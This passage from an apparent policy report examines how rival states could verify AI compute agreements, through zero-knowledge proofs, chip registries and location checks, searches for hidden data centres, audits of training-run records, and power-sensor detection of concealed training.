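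A proof of training has to cover far more work. At each step the trainer runs the model, works backwards through it to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a frontier run involves millions of such steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider zero-knowledge proofs of training usually too slow to be practical. They instead use fingerprints and occasional replay, which slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

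| Training work proved | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of an image classifier (Kaizen, 2024) | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.63 MB | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of a smaller image classifier (ZKAudit, 2024) | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | Liang and colleagues |
| One update (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | 10 million | Under 1 s | Not given | Liu and Sharma |
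| One fine-tuning step of a language model (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 250 s | Not given | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

VeriLoRA comes closest to working at the size of a modern language model, but it proves a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Even for this limited fine-tuning, proving a million steps would take one chip about eight years. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that current methods multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one hour of training would take the same chips about 57 years.

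Converting the model to whole numbers is also less acceptable when verifying training. A state can choose to run a whole-number model for inference, but a verifier of training wants to know what the chips actually computed, and they used rounded numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could overcome both problems. The state would commit in advance to its data, starting weights and model design. During training it would hash intermediate results, while network taps recorded the traffic between machines. The verifier would pick moments at random, and the state would prove in zero knowledge that the calculation at those moments was correct, rounding included. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mainly because the chips must be made to give identical results every time. They also estimate that a prototype would take about 36 months.

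Those figures are projections for a system that does not exist, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Both are important in current frontier models.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a finished model's test score, which takes the same amount of computation however long the training took. The proof can show what a model is able to do but not how much computing power was used to train it, so it would not verify a limit on training compute.

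### What the rival still learns

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights and intermediate values, but the statement being proved is public. In the systems of Liang and colleagues and of Anchuri and colleagues, the prover and the verifier both know the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect, so the verifier can work out the model's size. The training design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture secret in a private specification.

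Outputs can reveal something about the weights even when the proof doesn't. In the toy layer, the verifier learns from the first output that 3a + 4b = 2. A second well-chosen input would give another equation, which is enough to solve for both weights. A large model's weights are harder to recover this way, but a rival that collected many answers could use them to train an imitation.

Proving that a test score falls within an agreed range would reveal less about a model's capability than proving the exact score. A state that returns its proofs quickly also shows that it has computing power to spare, and a new cryptographic commitment may show when the state has finished a new model. The two sides could hide some of this timing information by exchanging proofs and commitments on fixed dates.

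### Claims that states could afford to prove

States can already afford to prove that a committed model gave a particular answer, even if the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Each proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as inference, so they could not prove every answer, but proving a random one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the cost of inference. A service that recorded ten million answers would then prove 1,000 of them. If 1% of the recorded answers had come from another model, the verifier would have a better than 99.9% chance of catching at least one, provided that the state had committed to the record before the sample was drawn.

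Proving test scores is also practical, at least for multiple-choice tests, where each answer can be a single token. At about nine seconds a question, one H100 running FlashProve could prove the answers to 1,000 short questions in under three hours. The prover would see the questions, so the verifier could not use questions it needed to keep secret.

Proofs of training take too much computation to be practical for anything beyond small models and single steps of fine-tuning. A state that wants to show it kept a frontier training run within a limit will need another method.

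## Could states verify reports of how much computing power they hold?

A limit on training does little to constrain a state that can train on chips its rival doesn't know about. Two rivals would therefore have to tell each other how many AI chips they own, of what kind, and in which buildings. This declaration is easier to check than most because a verifier can count chips without learning anything about the models that run on them, but it is hard to make sure that the list is complete.

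### Following chips from the factory

The best place to start counting chips is at the factories, because there are so few of them. TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, also dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from these plants through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner would report every move.

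Following chips in person is expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run and accompanied the sealed crates to their destination, which is hard to do for millions of chips. A cheaper method is to trace randomly chosen chips through contracts, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind layers of ownership.

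Chip smugglers have done both. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, perhaps a few hundred chips, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. In a much larger case, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry that recorded only the customer's name would have missed this, but one that tracked each chip to a building would be harder to fool.

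Chips from Chinese factories do not appear in TSMC's or Nvidia's records, so American inspectors would have to count them inside China's plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. If they are right, the United States would know where to send inspectors, but China would have to let them in. Tracking the chipmaking machines as well would give a rough ceiling on each plant's output.

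A new registry would also have to include the millions of chips already in use. Even a registry that covered 99% of 20 million chips would omit 200,000. China would have a particular reason to leave some out, since declaring smuggled chips could expose the people who supplied them. The two sides might need to agree not to use the declarations to prosecute anyone.

The registry would have to cover rented chips too, because a count of the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have rented advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and that the US Commerce Department began to require licences for large rentals of this kind in November 2026.

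### Counting and sealing

Nuclear arms control offers a model for checking the list on site. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would allow continuous monitoring of declared data centres. It cites another precedent, the more than 23,000 tamper-evident seals at nuclear facilities.

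Inspectors of a data centre would compare the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the registry. If a state had secretly moved 2,000 chips out of a hall of 100,000, inspectors who picked 200 chips at random from the registry and looked for them would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing, by the sampling formula given earlier. They could then seal the racks and leave cameras behind. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the building for hidden rooms that could hold more chips.

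However, a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. By Avellar and Grunewald's account, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, look for tampering with labels and test whether the equipment works.

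Inspectors could run a stronger test using the secret key inside each Nvidia chip. The inspector supplies a random number, and a genuine chip signs it with its key, which a replica cannot do. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from outside networks, because otherwise a replica could forward the number to the real chip elsewhere and send back its answer.

Less intrusive inspections are easier to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald consider video tours cheaper than visits but easier to fake, including with AI-generated video. They prefer telling the owner at short notice to send specific chips for inspection. A state might resist sending its chips to a rival, which could take them apart or tamper with them, but it might agree to send them to a neutral laboratory.

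### Measuring a chip's distance

A verifier could check where chips are between visits by measuring signal delay. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area.

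An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not nearer. If a landmark in Singapore received an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. This test fails if the owner has extracted the chip's secret key and answers from a different machine near the landmark.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen conclude in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. But they find significant shortcomings that they think have received too little attention. One gap, according to Avellar and Grunewald, is that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

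Locating chips by network delay suits export control better than a treaty between rivals. An export regulator needs to know whether a chip in Malaysia has gone to China, while a treaty verifier needs to know which building in China holds it. Moving a chip 50 km from a declared hall to a secret one changes the round-trip time by about half a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could hide. Putting a landmark server at every declared site would solve much of this problem, but the verifier would have to protect each server from the host state.

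The United States is close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting diverted chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

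Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the March 2026 version, Rehman (2026) notes that on-site audits are only one of the methods the department could choose, and that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. If an owner can predict when an audit will happen, they have time to move the evidence.

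Since 30 November, Nvidia has required cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

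Both schemes track chips outside the United States on behalf of the American government, so China would learn nothing from them about American holdings. Under a treaty, both sides would need to trust the landmarks and have equal access to the results. The treaty would also have to overcome China's suspicion of tracking features in American chips.

### Searching for undeclared sites

The methods so far apply to chips the verifier knows about. To find others, it has to search for undeclared data centres.

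Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, used public sources to trace 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But the data centres Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips. A wider search would find more, since Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from permits, company documents, satellite images and other public sources.

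Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China, without tracing them to particular companies. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Data centres can be spotted in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), all of which turns into heat. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it has cooling towers or chillers that would normally serve a much larger one. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above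 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence services may be able to find smaller data centres.

Electricity records can also reveal a hidden site, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some drawing up to 500 MW. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that no published study has measured how often the method raises false alarms.

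The verifier would also need the rival's utilities to provide accurate records, and the rival could avoid using the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply this much.

Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers also use suppliers' records to find customers that haven't declared a data centre. News reports, social media posts and insiders might point to other undeclared sites. None of these clues would prove a violation, so the verifier would need the right to inspect a suspicious building at short notice. States would find it hardest to allow these inspections at military bases, where they could also protect a hidden cluster most easily.

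A state that wanted to hide a data centre could put it underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. The sea is a less likely place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that large training runs need too much hands-on maintenance to be practical underwater, and that satellites would probably notice the construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100 chips on land, but that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

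### Why small violations are hardest to find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because more ordinary buildings resemble a small site than a large one. Checking a chip's serial number does not get harder when a violation needs fewer chips.

The effect depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

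| H100s at the site | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A very large cooling plant, unless disguised | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

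With a limit of 10^27, a cheating state would need a site of around 100,000 chips to finish within a year, and the verifier would have a good chance of finding it. If the limit were 10^24, a site of 1,000 chips could break the agreement in a month while looking like part of a hospital. The draft treaty mentioned above sets the lower limit and would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers and are too small for any satellite to find.

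Limits on computing power will also have to come down over time, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach a given capability. Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so a state could spread a training run over several small sites.

If every new chip went to a monitored site, a state could hide only chips it had set aside before the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips failed and fall further behind newer chips each year. The early years would therefore be the most dangerous, unless the agreement's limits fell faster than the hidden stock lost value.

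### What a declaration would give away

Serial numbers, signal delays and photographs of data centre roofs reveal nothing about model weights. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, says these checks would show a chip's approximate region but not its data or the models it trains. Inspectors inside a data centre are a greater risk because one could plant a listening device, so the host would want to search and escort them.

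The declarations would reveal a state's total capacity and, compared from year to year, how fast it was growing. They could also expose shortages. If China declared a finished but half-empty data centre, the United States would learn that its export controls were working and which chips China lacked. An enemy could also use a full list of addresses to choose bombing targets.

Intelligence services probably know much of this already. If a public research group can name the owners of 78% of frontier AI chips, a government with spy satellites and informants can presumably do better. But a rival government would most want to see the entries that told it something new, such as military clusters or chips bought through front companies. States therefore cannot avoid the loss of secrecy by declaring only what everyone knows.

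They could limit it by revealing the list gradually. Each state could declare its total and commit to a hashed map of its sites, like the one that Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed for North Korea's weapons. The verifier would open a few entries at random and send inspectors to count the chips. If its satellites spotted a suspicious building elsewhere, it could ask the state to open the entry for that location. If the entry listed nothing there, the verifier would have grounds for a visit. Each request would reveal something about what the satellites can see, so the verifier should also ask about places chosen at random.

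## Could states verify that a declared training run obeyed a limit?

A verifier that knows how many chips a state owns can work out the most training those chips could do. To show that a particular run stayed below a limit, or used only agreed code and data, the state also has to keep a record of the run, and the verifier has to test that record without obtaining the model's weights.

### Counting the operations

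Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for auditing cloud companies that also works for a training run:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a state declares a run on 20,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation (the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice), the chips together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach the limit after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

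The verifier can check the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a run uses, varies widely. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15–35% for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the pre-training figures, the same chips would need between 165 and 386 days to reach the limit. The verifier could assume full speed, but then an honest state would have to stop after 58 days. The treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

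A verifier that could confirm the numbers of weights and training tokens could calculate a run's total operations without estimating utilisation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. This implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

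States would still have to agree on what counts as part of a training run. A new model may start from an older one or be trained on a larger one's answers, and its developer may have abandoned several earlier attempts. Ansari cites a warning by Casper and colleagues that such ambiguities create loopholes.

### Sampling a record of the run

The standard design for checking a declared run comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Later proposals, including those by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, draw on it.

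1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the state's own storage, and hashes the copy. Each chip holds only a piece of a large model. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The state keeps a transcript of the run. This contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
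3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the logged hashes.
4. For each logged hash, the state must point to the transcript that accounts for it.
5. The state loads that transcript into a jointly secured facility, or trusted cluster. The cluster starts from a randomly chosen checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares its result with the saved weights.
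6. If enough segments match, agreed programs in the cluster add up the operations, or examine the code and data, and release only the answer.

The moments in step 1 have to be random because a state that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumed that the chips were H100s and logged their weights once every ten days on average.

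| Operations in the run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold inspectors plan for, since a log is unlikely to be made just after a run crosses that threshold. To catch runs at the limit, inspectors would have to set their threshold at half the limit.

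Repeating the segments takes much more work than reading the logs. By the sampling formula given earlier, checking 300 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding a falsehood that affects 1% of them. If the state has saved 10,000 checkpoints of a 10^26 FLOP run, 300 segments are 3% of the training, and repeating them would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 87 days. Saving 100,000 checkpoints would shorten the segments and cut the time to nine days, but the checkpoints would fill about 100 petabytes of storage, since Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte.

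### Forged transcripts

Shavit adapted the idea of replaying segments of a training run from proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such proofs. Treaty verification has to withstand a stronger forger, because the state being checked has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the original run.

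The verifier also cannot demand an exact match, because rounding differences accumulate until even an honest repeat diverges from the original. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, accepts any result within a set boundary, which depends on how many steps the checker repeats. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running averages that a training program carries from one step to the next. A forger could alter these averages to steer later updates.

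Two honest runs that start from different random weights produce completely different models. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore requires the developer to publish the data, design and settings before training, and uses a separate model to look for anomalies in the sequence of saved weights. This could help verify a run that nobody can repeat exactly, but a state with a copy of the anomaly detector could practise evading it. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

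Shavit proposes two rules that would make forgery harder. First, the state would have to generate its starting weights from a short published seed. Otherwise it could report one long run as several short ones, each under the limit and each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Second, it would have to commit to its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know which weights the chips would log. The second rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training.

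Random sampling has a weakness when the rule limits compute. A state could hide half of a run by cutting out the middle and joining the two ends with one false segment. A random check of 3% of the segments would miss the false one 97% of the time. The verifier should therefore repeat the segments in which the weights moved furthest, as well as a random sample. The chip logs also help, since weights logged during the missing half would not match anything in the transcript.

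Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to detect code and data designed to fool partial reruns. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult overall to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run, partly because reruns need a facility that both sides trust.

### Replaying steps during the run

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system of fingerprints and occasional replays, avoids storing most checkpoints. At every step, it multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, narrow matrix to produce a much smaller block, called a sketch. It hashes the sketches, the optimiser state and the data, and records these hashes before and after the step. It then calculates a random draw from those records to determine whether to replay the step.

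The system replays steps on the developer's own chips while the necessary numbers are still available. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps. A single step that broke the declared procedure would therefore go undetected 99% of the time, but 300 such steps would all go undetected only 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma built the system to show other researchers that a developer did not train on undeclared data, and this sampling rate suits that purpose. A treaty version would again need to replay the largest jumps, because a state could use a single false step to bring in weights it had trained elsewhere.

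The sketch is quick to compute, and anyone who modifies the weights without altering it has to change many of them at once. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch. The system detected every attempt whose results they plotted.

They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The slowdown of up to 19% comes from tests on two chips, where training also needed up to 1.11 times as much memory. With a 19% slowdown, the 145-day run would take about 172 days. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. Nobody has shown what the overhead would be on 20,000 chips.

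Rivals would also have to change whom the system trusts, because the verifier handles the model's weights. It needs the complete weights and optimiser state from the start of training. If the run starts from scratch, these are random numbers that reveal little beyond the model's dimensions, and checking them confirms that the country has not hidden any earlier training. If the run continues from an existing model, as reinforcement learning does, the starting weights are the secret that the country wants to protect. The verifier also needs the final weights to compare the finished model with the last sketch.

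The comparison would therefore have to take place in a trusted cluster. This could be small, because Liu and Sharma checked their records on a single core of an ordinary processor. The program that makes the records is a harder problem because it runs on the developer's machine. The fast version relies on the developer being unable to take apart its scrambled code, but a state with months to study the code probably could. Liu and Sharma's alternative is to prove cryptographically that the program ran correctly, which would take longer. Zero-knowledge proofs of the training itself are still too slow for a full frontier run.

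The same records could help verify a promise to use only agreed code and data. They include a fingerprint of the training program and of every short passage of training text, so a verifier could check whether a forbidden document was in the data. A reworded copy would have different fingerprints, so the trusted cluster would have to read the data itself to find it.

### Does a compute limit still track danger?

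Laws already use compute to pick out models that need more scrutiny. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. The United States also had a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 until January 2025. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. By those estimates, both models would fall below a limit of 10^26.

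Better algorithms let developers reach more capability within any fixed compute limit, but estimates of how quickly this happens differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests the rate could be tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches its much higher figure by tracking the model that used the least compute to reach each level of capability, although the result depends on the author's own weighting of those levels. MIRI also wrote the draft agreement and employs Barnett and Rahman.

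| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations achieve what 10^26 do now |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Developers have also improved models after pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. A treaty could count reinforcement learning towards the limit, but it would have to include the compute used to generate the many attempts the model learns from. Generating those attempts is inference, so a rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would miss much of the total.

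Inference after training is harder to bring under the limit. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A limit on training doesn't cover the extra computation during inference. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's finding that developers can stay below a threshold by fine-tuning or enlarging existing models, or by reusing parts of them.

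The best argument for limiting training compute is that everything after training would be even harder for states to control. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, states would have to watch much smaller clusters, and they might never be able to prove they had deleted every copy. The exception is a model that became dangerous only with very heavy inference, because it would still need a large cluster, which the agreement would already monitor.

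A limit on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. But a limit on each run would leave developers plenty of compute for experiments, because final training runs account for less than half of their spending on research computing. Barnett also warns that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone.

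States could keep lowering the limit, but this would make cheating easier to hide. Rahman simulated training spread over small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s and linked by ordinary internet connections, for up to two years:

| Operations | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

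The estimates for the larger runs are uncertain, since the biggest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. They also overstate what a state would gain by cheating. In the simulation, memory limits at the small sites lead to a poorly proportioned model, so the 10^26-operation run only matches a model trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre. Even so, a state could evade a limit of 10^24 operations cheaply. It could also train openly up to the limit and continue at small sites, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread out than pre-training.

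A compute limit is therefore most useful for a year or two at a time. It would stay useful longer as a trigger for safety tests. The European Union uses its threshold this way, and Ansari recommends something similar. A model below the threshold could still be dangerous, but Ansari cites work by Puri showing that a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt ordinary academic and business computing.

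### What the rival would learn

If chips send their logs to a server as they work, a verifier who sees only hashes can still tell from their number and timing when training starts, when it pauses and how many chips take part. Keeping the hashes on the chips would hide the timing until an inspection.

A rival could also work out the model's size. The records in Training Witnesses show the number of steps and the amount of text. If a state disclosed that a run used 15 trillion tokens and 9 × 10^25 operations, the formula of six operations per weight per token would give about a trillion weights. A trusted cluster could avoid this by reporting only that the total was under the limit.

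The fingerprints of the training text would let a rival test whether any document it already had was in the data. That could expose a developer's sources, including any the developer had no right to use. The state could keep the fingerprints inside the trusted cluster and allow only agreed searches.

Replaying a segment from a stored transcript carries the greatest risk of exposing the weights. When a state reveals one entry in a list of missile silos, the rest stay secret, but a checkpoint contains every weight in the model. The checkpoint for a single late segment would give a thief nearly the finished model. The state could not offer only early segments, because the verifier needs to check the whole run. Sampling therefore reduces the verifier's work but does little to protect the weights, whose secrecy depends on the security of the trusted cluster.

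## Could states detect hidden training on declared chips?

A state might agree to pause all large training runs, or to use certain chips only for inference, which means running finished models. Its rival would have no training record to check, so it would want other evidence that chips declared for inference are not secretly training a new model. A sensor on a power cable can provide this evidence without the verifier seeing any model, because training and inference use electricity in different ways.

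### How training shows in the power supply

Training and inference both run a forward pass through the model, but each training step adds a backward pass to calculate changes to the weights and an optimizer update to apply them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A chip therefore uses about three times as much energy to train on a token as to run it through a finished model.

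The update is the easiest part of training to recognise. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the chip probably spends much of the update waiting for its memory. Its power draw drops sharply for a moment, which doesn't happen in inference.

Training also makes a large cluster's power draw rise and fall regularly. The chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Their power draw falls by about 30% during each exchange, so the power supplied to the whole building follows the same cycle. Chips that serve users handle requests arriving at random moments, so their power draw varies without a regular cycle.

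A verifier can record these patterns by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses changes in current, around a chip's power cable. The coil belongs to the verifier and has no connection to the chip's software or data.

### Recognising training on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

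Rahman and Tajdari got a similar result without a coil. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was also over 99% accurate on undisguised work from a type of chip that was not in its training data. But a state that controls the machine could forge these readings, so the method has the same weakness as hardware attestation.

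Both teams also tried to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings using four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the hardest one. A rule based on the drop in power during the optimizer update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

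Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises for training. Their classifier recognised an average of 92% of disguised training from families it had not seen before. The rate fell to 43–87% when the person designing the disguise could study the previous version of the classifier. Disguises that spread training over several chips were caught at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because a large run needs many chips.

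A classifier that judged a chip's activity every five seconds would make 17,280 judgments a day. If 3% were wrong, it would make about 500 mistakes a day on every chip, so a verifier would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm.

### Learning only the permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an approach to continuous monitoring that Scher and Thiergart had described earlier. The detector learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheater might disguise training.

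Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor examined five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when three out of five successive readings looked wrong. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among permitted inference. The monitor caught all of them, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step.

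It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one sensor each would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

The reference recordings of permitted work are a more serious weakness. Some teach the detector what is normal, and others set its alarm threshold. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor missed every part of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It raised no alarms on permitted work either, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. An honest mistake could be just as damaging. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings that taught the detector but kept them in those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

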